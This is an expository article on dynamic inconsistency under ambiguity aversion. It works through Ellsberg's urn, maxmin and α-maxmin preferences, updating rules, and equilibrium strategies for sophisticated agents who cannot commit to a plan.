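# Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity aversion, and equilibrium strategies for an agent who cannot commit

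## Ambiguity, sets of priors and choices made in stages

Dynamic inconsistency occurs when a plan that an agent judged best at the start no longer looks best to her partway through, although nothing has happened that the plan did not provide for. Economists first studied the problem in people whose patience changes with time. It also arises from beliefs, in agents who dislike ambiguity, which is uncertainty in which the agent cannot settle on a single probability for the relevant events. In the standard model, such an agent judges each option by its worst case over a set of plausible probabilities. This works well enough for a single choice. But when she chooses in stages and receives news in between, the worst case can change after the news, and she may then want to abandon her own plan.

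### Ellsberg's urn

The leading theory of rational choice in the 1950s did not allow for ambiguity. The statistician Leonard Savage had proposed a set of postulates, and an agent who obeys them acts as though she held a single probability distribution and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much she values each outcome. On this view, an observer can infer her beliefs from her bets. If she would rather bet on rain than on sunshine for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely.

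Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described bets from which an observer cannot infer the agent's probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the other 60 are blue or green in an undisclosed proportion. (Ellsberg's balls were red, black and yellow; these colours come from a two-stage version of the problem in Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2010).) One ball is drawn at random. The agent chooses between winning $100 if the ball is amber and winning $100 if it is blue. Separately, she chooses between winning $100 if the ball is blue or green and winning $100 if it is amber or green.

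People very often prefer a bet on amber to one on blue, and a bet on blue or green to one on amber or green. The bets they choose have known probabilities of winning, 1/3 for amber and 2/3 for blue or green. The probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and that of amber or green anything from 1/3 to 1.

No single probability distribution fits this pair of choices. If a, b and g are the probabilities of amber, blue and green, then choosing amber over blue requires a > b, but choosing blue-or-green over amber-or-green requires b + g > a + g, which means b > a. The agent's attitude to money cannot explain the choices, because every bet pays one of the same two amounts.

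The choices violate the postulate that Savage called the sure-thing principle, under which, if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that common payment should not affect the ranking between them. Bets on amber and on blue both pay nothing on green. Raising the green payment to $100 in each turns them into the bets on amber-or-green and blue-or-green, and reverses the agent's ranking. Savage's defence of the principle has some force. If the agent would favour amber on learning that the ball is not green, and would be indifferent on learning that it is, it is hard to see why she should not favour amber before she learns.

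Ellsberg gathered his evidence by informally questioning people, many of them prominent theorists. Some, including Paul Samuelson, followed the postulates. Others violated them and stood by their choices after reflection, as Savage himself did when Ellsberg last asked him. Experimenters have since confirmed the typical pattern, according to the survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013).

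### Judging an act by a set of priors

These people are not weighing outcomes by a probability, but they must still be using what they know about the urn. Ellsberg pointed out that they cannot simply be comparing the worst payoffs, since all four bets have the same worst payoff ($0) and the same best one ($100). They know that amber has probability exactly 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between blue and green.

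A state is a complete description of whatever the agent is uncertain about, here the colour of the ball. An act is a function f that assigns an outcome to each state. The function u gives the utility of each outcome, and Eₚ[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the probability distribution p. The agent's set of priors, C, consists of the distributions she regards as plausible at the start. For the urn, the natural set contains every distribution with P(amber) = 1/3 and P(blue) = b, where b runs from 0 to 2/3.

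Maxmin expected utility, or maxmin for short, values an act by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min { Eₚ[u(f)] : p ∈ C }

The agent then picks the act with the highest V. An act's worst-case prior is the distribution that yields the minimum. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in 1989). They suggest that Ellsberg's subject has "too little information to form a prior", so she considers a set of priors and guards against the least favourable one.

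If the utility of $100 is 1 and the utility of $0 is 0, a bet's expected utility is its probability of winning. The four bets then have the following values.

| Bet | Probability of winning | Worst-case prior | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 1/3 | any | 1/3 |
| Blue | b | b = 0 | 0 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | any | 2/3 |
| Amber or green | 1 − b | b = 2/3 | 1/3 |

Amber beats blue by 1/3 to 0, and blue-or-green beats amber-or-green by 2/3 to 1/3, which is Ellsberg's pattern. The third column matters most for what follows, because it shows that the worst-case prior depends on the act. The agent values the bet on blue as though the urn held no blue balls, and the bet on amber-or-green as though all 60 unknown balls were blue, even though the urn and her information are the same.

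The set need not be so extreme. Machina and Siniscalchi note that any set gives the same rankings if it fixes the probability of amber at 1/3 and lets that of blue range from somewhat below 1/3 to somewhat above it. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive C from the agent's preferences, not from physical facts about the urn. They drop the full independence axiom of expected utility, under which mixing two acts with any third act does not change their ranking, and keep it only for mixtures with a constant act, one that pays the same in every state. They also assume uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. Together with the usual conditions (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for acts that are better in every state), these axioms hold exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex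 set of priors represent the agent's choices by the maxmin formula. The set is unique unless she is indifferent among all acts.

The urn illustrates uncertainty aversion. A bet on blue has maxmin value 0, and so does a bet on green. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent holds, her chance of winning is ½b + ½(2/3 − b) = 1/3, whatever the probability b of blue. The mixture is worth more to her than either bet because each bet hedges the other. For an expected-utility agent, the mixture is worth exactly the average of the two bets.

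### Between the worst case and the best

Maxmin describes someone who attends to nothing but the worst prior. A looser rule, α-maxmin expected utility (α-maxmin), also gives weight to the best one:

V(f) = α · min { Eₚ[u(f)] : p ∈ C } + (1 − α) · max { Eₚ[u(f)] : p ∈ C }, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 1 this is maxmin, and at α = 0 the agent considers only the best case. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002; final version 2004) offered axioms for the rule in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*. They aimed to separate two things that maxmin combines, how much ambiguity the agent perceives (represented by the set C) and how she feels about it (represented by α).

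In the urn example, the bet on amber is still worth 1/3 and the bet on blue-or-green 2/3, since neither depends on b. The bet on blue is now worth (2/3)(1 − α), and the bet on amber-or-green is worth 1 − (2/3)α. An agent with α above 1/2 therefore prefers amber to blue and blue-or-green to amber-or-green, which are Ellsberg's choices. An agent with α equal to 1/2 is indifferent in both choices, and an agent with α below 1/2 makes the opposite choices, as a minority of Ellsberg's respondents did.

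Machina and Siniscalchi warn that choices alone do not determine α and C separately. For example, an agent with α = 2/3 and the full set of priors, with b from 0 to 2/3, values an act that gives utilities x on amber, y on blue and z on green at x/3 + (4/9)·min(y, z) + (2/9)·max(y, z). A pure maxmin agent whose b runs only from 2/9 to 4/9 uses the same formula. The two agents therefore value every bet on this urn identically, although the first perceives a lot of ambiguity and dislikes it moderately, while the second perceives less and dislikes it as much as possible. Machina and Siniscalchi also report a later finding, by Jürgen Eichberger and colleagues, that the 2004 axioms can hold only when α is 0 or 1. The formula can still model behaviour between the extremes, but its foundations are weaker than those of maxmin.

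### Plans, selves and updating

Everything so far happens at one moment. A decision tree represents choices made over time. It branches at decision points, where the agent picks an action, and at points where she learns something about the state, until each path ends in an outcome. A plan names one action for every decision point she could reach. Once she has fixed a plan, her outcome depends only on the state, so each plan amounts to an act and she can value it as one. A self is the agent at one decision point, with the information and preferences she has there.

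An agent with one prior forms her later selves' beliefs by Bayes' rule. When she learns that event E has occurred, she sets the probability of everything outside E to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. An agent with a set of priors can update every prior in the set this way and keep all the results, which is called prior-by-prior updating or full Bayesian updating. Suppose she hears that the ball is not green. The prior with P(blue) = b now gives amber the probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which equals 1 when b = 0 and 1/3 when b = 2/3. The probability of amber was exactly 1/3 before the news, and now it ranges from 1/3 to 1.

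Another rule is maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in later work. The agent keeps only the priors that made the observed event most probable. Here that leaves only b = 2/3, so she becomes sure that amber has probability 1/3 and blue 2/3. The choice of rule can therefore change which colour she bets on. Ghirardato and colleagues give one argument for updating every prior. Call one act unambiguously better than another if it is at least as good under every prior in the set. Prior-by-prior updating is then exactly the rule that keeps these rankings consistent when news arrives.

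When the priors disagree on a ranking, dynamic consistency is a further requirement. It requires that a plan judged best at the start still be judged best at every later point it reaches. Let fEg be the act that pays what f pays if event E occurs and what g pays otherwise. In the form that Ghirardato and colleagues use, dynamic consistency means that the agent weakly prefers fEg to g at the start if and only if she weakly prefers f to g after learning E.

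Consequentialism requires that an agent's choice at a decision point depend only on what can still happen from there, and not on options she turned down earlier or events that could have occurred but did not. If she knows that the ball is not green, the prize she would have won on green should not affect her choice. Prior-by-prior updating satisfies this requirement because every updated prior gives green probability zero.

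### Why a single prior never causes a reversal

An expected-utility agent who updates by Bayes' rule satisfies both requirements. For any act f and any event E that she may learn about,

Eₚ[u(f)] = p(E) · Eₚ[u(f) | E] + p(not E) · Eₚ[u(f) | not E]

This is the law of iterated expectations, also known as the tower property, which Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, identify as the source of time consistency in ordinary stopping problems. Today's value is an average of tomorrow's values, and the weights p(E) and p(not E) are the same for every act. Compare fEg with g. They pay the same outside E, so the last term cancels, and what remains is

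Eₚ[u(fEg)] − Eₚ[u(g)] = p(E) · ( Eₚ[u(f) | E] − Eₚ[u(g) | E] )

As long as E has positive probability, the two sides have the same sign. Improving a branch improves the whole tree, and in proportion.

Suppose the agent knows that the urn holds 30 amber, 40 blue and 20 green balls. She will hear whether the ball drawn is amber. If it is, she collects a payment worth x. If not, she bets on blue or green, and a correct bet is worth 1. After hearing "not amber", she gives blue a probability of 2/3 and green 1/3, so she values the bet on blue 1/3 more than the bet on green. Before hearing anything, she values the plan to bet on blue at x/3 + 4/9 and the plan to bet on green at x/3 + 2/9. The difference is 2/9, which is the later difference of 1/3 multiplied by 2/3, the probability that the ball is not amber. It does not depend on x. She can therefore solve the tree backwards, settling the last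 choice before the earlier ones, and be sure of ending with the plan that was best at the outset.

Siniscalchi proves the converse as well. In a framework that assumes consequentialism, preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the initial ranking obeys the sure-thing principle and later rankings come from it by Bayesian updating. Violations of the sure-thing principle thus underlie both Ellsberg's choices and reversed plans. The result concerns only the events that the agent may learn, so a maxmin agent can dislike ambiguity and remain consistent if the set of priors is rectangular, meaning that it is suited to the order in which news arrives.

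The calculation above fails for other sets of priors. The iterated-expectations formula still holds for each prior, but the agent takes the minimum over all of them, and the minimising prior depends on the entire plan. Changing the plan's payoffs in one branch may therefore change the worst-case prior. This would shift the weights on the branches and could change the value of a branch whose payoffs stayed the same, so the terms no longer cancel.

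Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that even without uncertainty, a consumer who discounts the future at anything but a constant rate will revise her spending plan merely because time has passed. Under ambiguity, she can reverse her plan even if her tastes and patience stay the same, because new information changes which prior is the worst.

An agent with one fixed prior can work backwards to find a plan that is best at the start and that every later self will carry out. What can replace this method when the probability she uses to evaluate plans may change from one stage to the next?

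## How new information reverses a maxmin plan

Siniscalchi gives a two-stage decision about Ellsberg's urn of 30 amber balls and 60 blue or green ones in which a maxmin agent's worst-case prior changes, and her plan changes with it.

### The urn tree

Someone draws a ball and keeps it hidden. At time 0, the agent chooses between a safe option, s, and a contingent option, c. Both pay x if the ball is green, and she knows from the start whether x is 0 or 1. If the ball is amber or blue, s pays 1/2. If she chose c and the ball is amber or blue, she learns only that it is not green, and at time 1 she bets on one of the two colors. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. All payoffs are in units of utility. She may not randomize at either decision point, because that would let her hedge between amber and blue.

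She has three plans: s, "c then amber" and "c then blue". Suppose first that x = 1. Then "c then amber" pays 1 on amber or green, and "c then blue" pays 1 on blue or green, so these two plans amount to the second pair of bets in Ellsberg's problem. The set of priors is the same as before, and b, the probability of blue, ranges from 0 to 2/3.

| When | Option | Expected utility if P(blue) = b | Worst-case prior | Maxmin value |
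|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | c then blue | 2/3 | any | 2/3 |
| Time 0 | s | 5/6 − b/2 | b = 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Time 0 | c then amber | 1 − b | b = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Time 1, after "not green" | bet on amber | (1/3)/(1/3 + b) | b = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Time 1, after "not green" | bet on blue | b/(1/3 + b) | b = 0 | 0 |

At time 0, "c then blue" is the best plan. But if she chooses c and hears "not green", the bet on amber is worth 1/3 to her and the bet on blue is worth nothing, so she wants to switch to amber. She would then end up with "c then amber", the plan she ranked last at time 0.

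The news itself is not bad for blue. Under every prior, ruling out green leaves the probability of blue at least as high as it was, and its range is still 0 to 2/3. What she has lost is a hedge. At time 0, blue and green offset each other: if the urn holds no blue balls, it holds 60 green ones, and the plan pays on those instead. Whatever the split, 60 of the 90 balls win. The value of "c then blue" under a given prior has two parts,

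(2/3 − b) · 1 + (1/3 + b) · b/(1/3 + b)

where the first comes from the green branch and the second from the bet on blue. At b = 0, the whole 2/3 comes from green. At b = 2/3, it all comes from blue. Once she knows that the ball is not green, only the fraction b/(1/3 + b) matters, and its minimum is 0, at b = 0. That prior did no harm to the plan at time 0, because it put 60 winning green balls in the urn. At time 1 it is the worst case, since those balls can no longer win her anything.

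The bet on amber has the same worst-case prior, b = 2/3, and the same value, 1/3, before and after the news. The reversal comes entirely from the fall in the value of blue.

When x = 0, "c then amber" is a plain bet on amber, worth 1/3. Option s is worth 1/6 and "c then blue" is worth 0, with b = 0 as the worst case for both. After "not green", the bets on amber and blue are worth 1/3 and 0, as before, because x no longer matters. The agent plans to bet on amber and then does so. The worst-case prior shifts here too, since every prior gives "c then amber" the same value at time 0, but only b = 2/3 minimises the value of the bet on amber at time 1. So a shift in the worst case makes a reversal possible but does not guarantee one.

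Intermediate values of x show where the conflict begins. At time 0 "c then blue" is worth 2x/3 and "c then amber" is worth 1/3, so she ranks the blue plan higher whenever x is above 1/2. At time 1 she always prefers amber. (Between 1/2 and 3/4 she would rather take s than either, so "c then blue" is her best plan only when x exceeds 3/4.)

The reversal also occurs with a narrower set of priors. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, consider the same urn with the probability of blue between 1/6 and 1/2. At the start, blue-or-green is worth 2/3 and amber-or-green 1/2. After "not green", amber is worth 2/5 and blue 1/3. If the ball is green, both plans pay and the agent is indifferent. She therefore prefers the blue plan now, even though she will like the amber plan at least as much whichever news arrives. Epstein and Schneider can restore consistency by enlarging the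 set of priors, but the enlarged set also reverses her initial ranking.

The plan reverses for any range centred on 1/3, however narrow. If b runs from 1/3 − d to 1/3 + d, blue-or-green beats amber-or-green by d at time 0, and amber beats blue by d²/(4/9 − d²) at time 1. These margins are 1/6 and 1/15 when d = 1/6, and 0.01 and about 0.0002 when d = 0.01. An agent who perceives only slight ambiguity therefore still reverses her plan, although her preference at time 1 is very weak.

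### Three premises and the sure-thing principle

The urn tree is one case of a general conflict. In this setting, dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction together imply Savage's postulate P2, often called the sure-thing principle. Reduction is the assumption that the agent values a plan as the act it amounts to, so two plans with the same payoff in every state are equally good. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used the name for an informal idea about dominance, which he offered as the motivation for P2.

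Suppose that an agent satisfies all three and prefers a bet on amber to a bet on blue, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

1. By reduction, she prefers "c then amber" to "c then blue" at time 0 when x = 0, because these plans are the bets on amber and on blue.
2. By dynamic consistency, she also prefers amber at time 1 when x = 0.
3. By consequentialism, she prefers amber at time 1 when x = 1, because x is the payoff on green and the ball is not green.
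4. By dynamic consistency again, she prefers "c then amber" at time 0 when x = 1.
5. By reduction, she prefers the bet on amber-or-green to the bet on blue-or-green.

Most of Ellsberg's respondents chose the other way at the last step. They must therefore violate at least one of the premises.

The general proof is similar. Let E be an event that the agent may learn about, and let f and g be two acts. Combine each with a common act h that applies if E does not occur. Dynamic consistency makes her initial ranking of the two combinations agree with her ranking after E, and consequentialism makes that later ranking independent of h. So her initial ranking cannot depend on h either, as P2 requires.

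For the converse, Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* returns to Savage's definition of conditional preference. An agent prefers f to g given E if, for some h, she prefers the act that pays f on E and h elsewhere to the act that pays g on E and h elsewhere. This definition makes sense only if the ranking is the same for every h, which the sure-thing principle guarantees. Ellsberg's choices violate that principle. Given that the ball is not green, the agent's initial preferences favour betting on amber if green pays 0 and on blue if green pays 1.

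Savage argued informally along these lines, but *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) was the first paper to prove the link between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating explicitly in a fully subjective setting, where the agent is given no probabilities. An earlier paper, *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993), relaxes consequentialism. It drops Savage's P2, keeps his other postulates and adds dynamic consistency. The agent's beliefs must then still be a single probability distribution that she updates by Bayes' rule. She may depart from expected utility in how she treats known risks, but she cannot make Ellsberg's choices, because no single distribution fits them.

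An agent who does make those choices must give up a premise, and the consequences depend on which one. If she gives up dynamic consistency, her plans will sometimes reverse, and predicting her behaviour requires a further theory of how she deals with that. If she gives up consequentialism, she can carry out her original plan, but her bet will depend on a prize she can no longer win. After the same news and with the same two bets on offer, she picks blue if green would have paid 1 and amber if it would have paid 0. If she gives up reduction, she may value "c then blue" differently from a single bet on blue-or-green, although both pay the same in every state. There can be good reasons for that, since people may care when they learn the outcome as well as what it is, but nothing in Ellsberg's problem suggests such a concern. A modeller can also keep all three premises and allow only sets of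 priors that never produce the conflict in the decision tree being studied.

### Does the reversal discredit Ellsberg's choices?

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued from this result that an agent who sees what her Ellsberg choices lead to in a decision tree ought to find them absurd and revise them. Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the agent's ranking of plans at time 0 describes which bet she would like to commit to, and is not a choice between amber and blue. At time 1 she ranks the bets themselves, on different information. She can hold both preferences without contradiction because they are over different things. If she has thought the matter over and stands by them, an observer who objects is expressing his own taste for dynamic consistency.

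That answers the charge of incoherence, but it does less to show that the preferences serve her well, since an agent who cannot commit may end up with a plan she ranked below the safe option. The theorem also does not establish which premise is weakest. Someone who finds the Ellsberg choices compelling can start from them and conclude that dynamic consistency is too strong a requirement.

Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, instead questions whether the argument applies to Ellsberg's original problem at all. In the five steps above, the agent expects to hear either "green" or "not green". Hill objects that the theorist chose those two possibilities, whereas dynamic consistency concerns the agent's own plans and therefore the news that she herself expects. If she thinks she might hear "green", "not green" or nothing, her choice between amber-or-green and blue-or-green is a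 plan for two later decision points rather than one, the first after "not green" and the second after silence. If she would favour amber after "not green" and blue after silence, dynamic consistency does not dictate her choice at time 0, and she can make Ellsberg's choices without violating any of the premises.

This rescues the one-shot choices, but not the combination of preferences in the urn tree, where the agent knows exactly what she will be told. Hill accepts this and argues that an agent who really expects only "green" or "not green", and who is dynamically consistent, must hold a set of priors suited to that tree, and the set used here is not. Finding out what she will be told later can therefore change her beliefs before she is told anything. Hill embraces this consequence, but it is harder to accept if the set of priors is supposed to represent what she knows about the urn, because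 a promise to announce whether the ball is green gives her no information about how many green balls there are.

### When the agent rebuilds her set of priors

In the urn tree, the agent keeps her original set of priors and updates each one by Bayes' rule. Many people who guard against a worst case don't do this. A retailer unsure of demand, for example, may re-estimate it each season and draw a new range of plausible values around the estimate. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan, 2026) shows that this practice can also reverse plans, for a reason unrelated to hedging.

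There are two states, high and low. The agent's central estimate of the probability of the high state is 0.5, and her set of priors runs from 0.3 to 0.7. She will see a signal that is right 80% of the time in either state, then choose between a safe payoff of 0.3 and a risky option that pays 1 in the high state and −1 in the low state. The risky option has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the high state.

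Suppose the signal points to high. The central estimate rises to 0.8. Bayes' rule turns the lowest prior, 0.3, into 0.24/0.38, about 0.63, and the highest, 0.7, into 0.56/0.62, about 0.90. The updated set is about [0.63, 0.90]. At the lowest probability in this set, the risky option is worth about 0.26, so the agent takes the safe payoff. If she instead builds a new set around 0.8, from 0.7 to 0.9, the risky option is worth at least 0.4 and she takes it.

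Updating alone would not have caused a reversal here. At the start, the plan "take the risky option if the signal points to high, and the safe payoff otherwise" has its lowest value at the prior 0.3. There it is worth 0.24 − 0.14 + 0.62 × 0.3 = 0.286, slightly less than the 0.3 she gets by always playing safe. The lowest prior is also the worst case after the signal, so the two evaluations agree. They differ only when she replaces the set. The same disagreement would arise for any safe payoff between 0.26 and 0.4, but for none outside that range. Yan proves that whenever two sets give some risky payoff different worst-case values, a safe payoff between those values leads to opposite choices under the two sets.

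She might hope to avoid the problem by choosing her new ranges more carefully. The difficulty is that ranges based on data normally shrink as data accumulate, and Bayesian updating does not shrink a set of priors in the way that this requires. This is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, Bayes' rule adds the same number to every prior, here log 4, or about 1.39. The initial set runs from −0.85 to 0.85 and the updated set from 0.54 to 2.23. The whole interval has moved, but its width is still 1.69. The rebuilt set runs from 0.85 to 2.20, a width of only 1.35. (In terms of probability the updated set does get narrower, from 0.40 to 0.27, because a given distance in log-odds covers less and less probability as p approaches 1. The agent is still learning.)

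Yan turns this observation into a theorem. It covers any rule that builds a set around the current estimate, where each set must match the Bayesian update of the one before. Evidence so weak that it hardly moves the estimate also hardly changes the set, so the rule must produce the same set tomorrow as today for the same estimate. The set's width therefore cannot depend on the date. If evidence can push the estimate in every direction, the width cannot depend on the estimate either, so it must be constant in log-odds. For the sets to shrink to the truth, that constant would have to be zero, which means a single prior and no ambiguity from the beginning. An agent can thus have at most two of the following: real ambiguity, sets that shrink to a point as she learns, and exact agreement with Bayesian updating.

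The theorem requires that the estimate give every state a positive probability, that the sets be closed and bounded and vary continuously with the estimate, and that arbitrarily weak evidence be available. The last condition holds for a noisy measurement on a continuous scale, but it fails if the only evidence is a signal that is always 80% accurate, because each such signal moves the log-odds up or down by 1.39. So the theorem does not cover repeated use of the signal in Yan's example, although the example holds without the theorem.

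An agent can avoid this kind of reversal by updating her original set and never rebuilding it. But then a range she chose when she knew little will keep its full width in log-odds however much she learns, and a statistician might reasonably regard that as a refusal to learn about the ambiguity itself. If she does rebuild her set, starting from a rectangular one does not prevent the reversal, because rectangularity makes judgements from a single set consistent over time, and at the next date she will be judging by another set. If she foresees this, she has to predict her later choices much as she would predict another person's.

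## Treating future selves as players: intrapersonal equilibrium in a finite decision tree

Strotz distinguished three types of consumers who will want to abandon their plans. Some never notice the conflict, some bind themselves in advance, and some plan around it. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021), a survey of research on time-inconsistent choice, still sorts agents this way.

### Naive, resolute and sophisticated agents

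A naive agent replans at every decision point without foreseeing that she will do so. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out even if she later prefers something else. A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices and takes them into account when making her first one.

When the green payoff x in the urn tree is 1, the agent favours "c then blue" at time 0 but prefers to bet on amber after "not green".

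| Agent | Choice at time 0 | Bet after "not green" | Value of the resulting plan at time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | c | blue | 2/3 |
| Sophisticated | s | none | 1/2 |
| Naive | c | amber | 1/3 |

The naive agent chooses c because she expects to bet on blue, but then bets on amber. The sophisticated agent foresees that c will end in a bet on amber, so she compares 1/3 from c with 1/2 from s and chooses s.

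The resolute agent's 2/3 is also the commitment value, the most that any plan is worth at time 0. An agent can reach the same value by precommitment, changing what her later self can do. Strotz did this when he took his annual salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, forgoing interest he could have used. In the urn tree, a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 1/6 in every state to have someone else place the bet on blue for her. A naive agent would give up nothing, because she already expects to place it herself. Some theorists, including Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, defend carrying out the original plan without precommitment.

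The three agents behave differently only if x is above 3/4. When x is below 1/4, "c then amber" is the best plan at time 0, and all of them follow it. When x is between 1/4 and 3/4, all of them take s.

In this tree, the sophisticated agent does at least as well as the naive one, judged by time-0 preferences. The time-1 self has no later self to predict, so she makes the same bet whether she is naive or sophisticated, and only the sophisticated agent takes that bet into account at time 0. In longer problems, naive and sophisticated agents may also behave differently at intermediate times, and sophistication can then leave the agent worse off. He and Zhou cite an example by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which an impatient agent decides when to collect a reward. The sophisticated agent is more inclined to collect it too early because she knows she would not hold out for long. The naive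 agent keeps expecting to hold out, so she waits longer and does better in the long run. He and Zhou conclude that there is no common standard for ranking the three types.

### The game between selves

To predict what a sophisticated agent will do in any tree, economists treat her selves as separate players, one for each decision point h. If the agent could hear either of two pieces of news at time 1, she has two possible time-1 selves, although only one of them will ever act. The self at h knows that some event E(h) has occurred, and she holds the set of priors that results from updating every prior in C on that event. (Every prior must give E(h) a positive probability. In the urn tree, the probability of "not green" is at least 1/3.)

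A strategy σ names an action for every decision point, including points that the agent will not reach if she follows it. Suppose that the self at h takes action a and that all later selves follow σ. What the agent receives then depends only on the state, so the whole continuation amounts to an act, f(h, a, σ). The self at h values it at

V(h, a, σ) = min { Eₚ[ u(f(h, a, σ)) | E(h) ] : p ∈ C }

The strategy is an intrapersonal equilibrium if, for every decision point h and every action a available there,

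V(h, σ(h), σ) ≥ V(h, a, σ)

No self can then gain by changing her own action if the later selves keep theirs. The condition is the same for an α-maxmin agent, except that the α-maxmin value replaces the minimum.

When x = 1, the strategy "s, and amber after 'not green'" is an equilibrium of the urn tree, because the time-1 self would get 1/3 from amber but 0 from blue, and the time-0 self gets 1/2 from s but would get 1/3 from c. The plan "c then blue" is not part of any equilibrium, because the time-1 self would switch to amber.

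In a finite tree, backward induction finds an equilibrium as follows.

1. Start with the decision points that have no further choices after them. At each one, update every prior on what the self there knows, work out the lowest conditional expected utility of each action, and keep the action for which it is highest.
2. Delete the other actions at those points.
3. Move to the decision points just before them. Each action there now leads to a single continuation, which amounts to an act. Find its lowest expected utility over the set of priors held at that point, and again keep the best action.
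4. Repeat until the first decision point. The actions that remain form the strategy.

This resembles dynamic programming, the standard method for an agent with a single prior. In dynamic programming, however, the two selves rank continuations the same way, so deleting an action that the later self rejects does not make the earlier self worse off. In the urn tree, deleting blue lowers the value of c at time 0 from 2/3 to 1/3. Strotz described the prospect of later disobedience as a constraint on the agent in addition to her budget.

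The earlier self also cannot use the later self's valuations. The time-1 self values the bet on blue at 0. If the time-0 self used that number, she would value "c then blue" at 0 too, since all 60 unknown balls might be blue. But by her own standards the plan is worth 2/3. She has to know which action the later self will take, and then value the whole continuation herself.

Yan gives an algorithm for an agent who rebuilds her set of priors at each date. Ordinary dynamic programming stores one value for each state at each date. Yan's algorithm stores t + 1 values for each state at date t, one for each self up to and including the current one. The current self's values determine the action, and the algorithm then records that action's value to each earlier self. If the number of states per date stays fixed, the work grows only with the square of the number of dates. This growth rate depends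 on each self having a rectangular set of priors, which lets her value a continuation one step at a time. The urn's set of priors is not rectangular, so the agent has to value each act as a whole.

### Ties between actions

Backward induction does not determine which action a self takes when she is indifferent between two, yet her choice may matter to an earlier self. Siniscalchi gives an example using the urn tree with x = 1 and a different set of priors. The urn now holds between 1 and 30 amber balls and between 2 and 15 blue ones, and the rest of the 90 are green. After "not green", the worst case for amber is 1 amber ball against 15 blue, and the worst case for blue is 2 blue balls against 30 amber, so both bets are worth 1/16.

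At time 0, however, "c then amber" is worth 5/6, because at most 15 of the 90 balls lose. Option s is worth 3/4, and "c then blue" is worth 2/3. The time-0 self therefore chooses c if the time-1 self would bet on amber, and s if she would bet on blue. Both strategies are equilibria. In the equilibrium with s, the time-0 self would benefit if both selves changed their actions, but neither gains by changing hers alone.

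Strotz's rule selects the better equilibrium. In what he called consistent planning, the agent looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". An indifferent self will follow either plan, so the earlier self may pick the one she prefers. Siniscalchi's definition of consistent planning makes this tie-breaking rule explicit, as does *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005). When several earlier selves care how a tie is broken, the self immediately before the tie decides. If she is also indifferent, the decision passes to the self before her.

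Siniscalchi notes that the tie-breaking rule is optimistic and so fits poorly with maxmin. The agent assumes the worst about the urn, but she also assumes that a later self who is indifferent will choose what she now prefers.

### When an equilibrium exists

Yan proves that a tree with finitely many histories and actions has an equilibrium if rewards are finite and the sets of priors are non-empty and compact. The proof uses backward induction, which works because each self chooses from finitely many actions, so at least one action has the highest value and no self needs to randomise.

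Problems arise when a self can choose from a continuum. Suppose that the probability of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2, as in Epstein and Schneider's version of the urn. After "not green", amber is then worth 2/5 and blue 1/3. Let the time-0 self add a bonus t to the prize for a correct bet on blue, at a cost of t/2 in every state. The bonus raises the later value of blue to (1 + t)/3, so the time-1 self is willing to bet on blue only if t is at least 1/5. At time 0, choosing c with the bonus and then betting on blue is worth 2/3 − t/3, so the agent wants the smallest bonus that will get the time-1 self to bet on blue.

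At t = 1/5 the time-1 self is indifferent. If she breaks the tie in favour of blue, as Strotz's rule requires, the time-0 self buys exactly this bonus and gets 3/5, slightly more than the 7/12 from s. If she breaks it in favour of amber, the time-0 self needs a bonus above 1/5 to induce blue. The time-0 self then has no best choice, because for any bonus above 1/5 there is a smaller one, still above 1/5, that is better.

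With three selves in a row, Strotz's rule can itself lead to this outcome. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari found such a case in 1973, and Gul and Pesendorfer present a version in which the selves disagree because of impatience. In their version, an agent consumes over four periods, and each self counts her own consumption in full and all later consumption at half its value. The choices are as follows.

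- In period 1 she picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8, and consumes 1 − γ.
- In period 2 she can consume 0.4, which guarantees her 1 in each of the last two periods. Alternatively, she can consume 1 and leave the next self a choice.
- That choice, in period 3, is between consuming γ at once and waiting to consume 1 in period 4.

The period-3 self waits if γ is below 1/2 and takes γ if it is above. The period-2 self consumes 1 only if she expects the period-3 self to wait. The period-1 self would rather the period-2 self consumed 0.4, so she wants γ to be just high enough to make the period-3 self take it, because γ comes out of her own consumption. The period-1 self's value is 2.2 − γ if γ is above 1/2 and 2 − γ otherwise. At exactly 1/2 the period-3 self is indifferent, and Strotz's rule breaks the tie in favor of the period-2 self, so the period-3 self waits, which is worse for the period-1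 self. The period-1 self therefore has no optimal choice, because she wants the smallest number above 1/2 and no such number exists.

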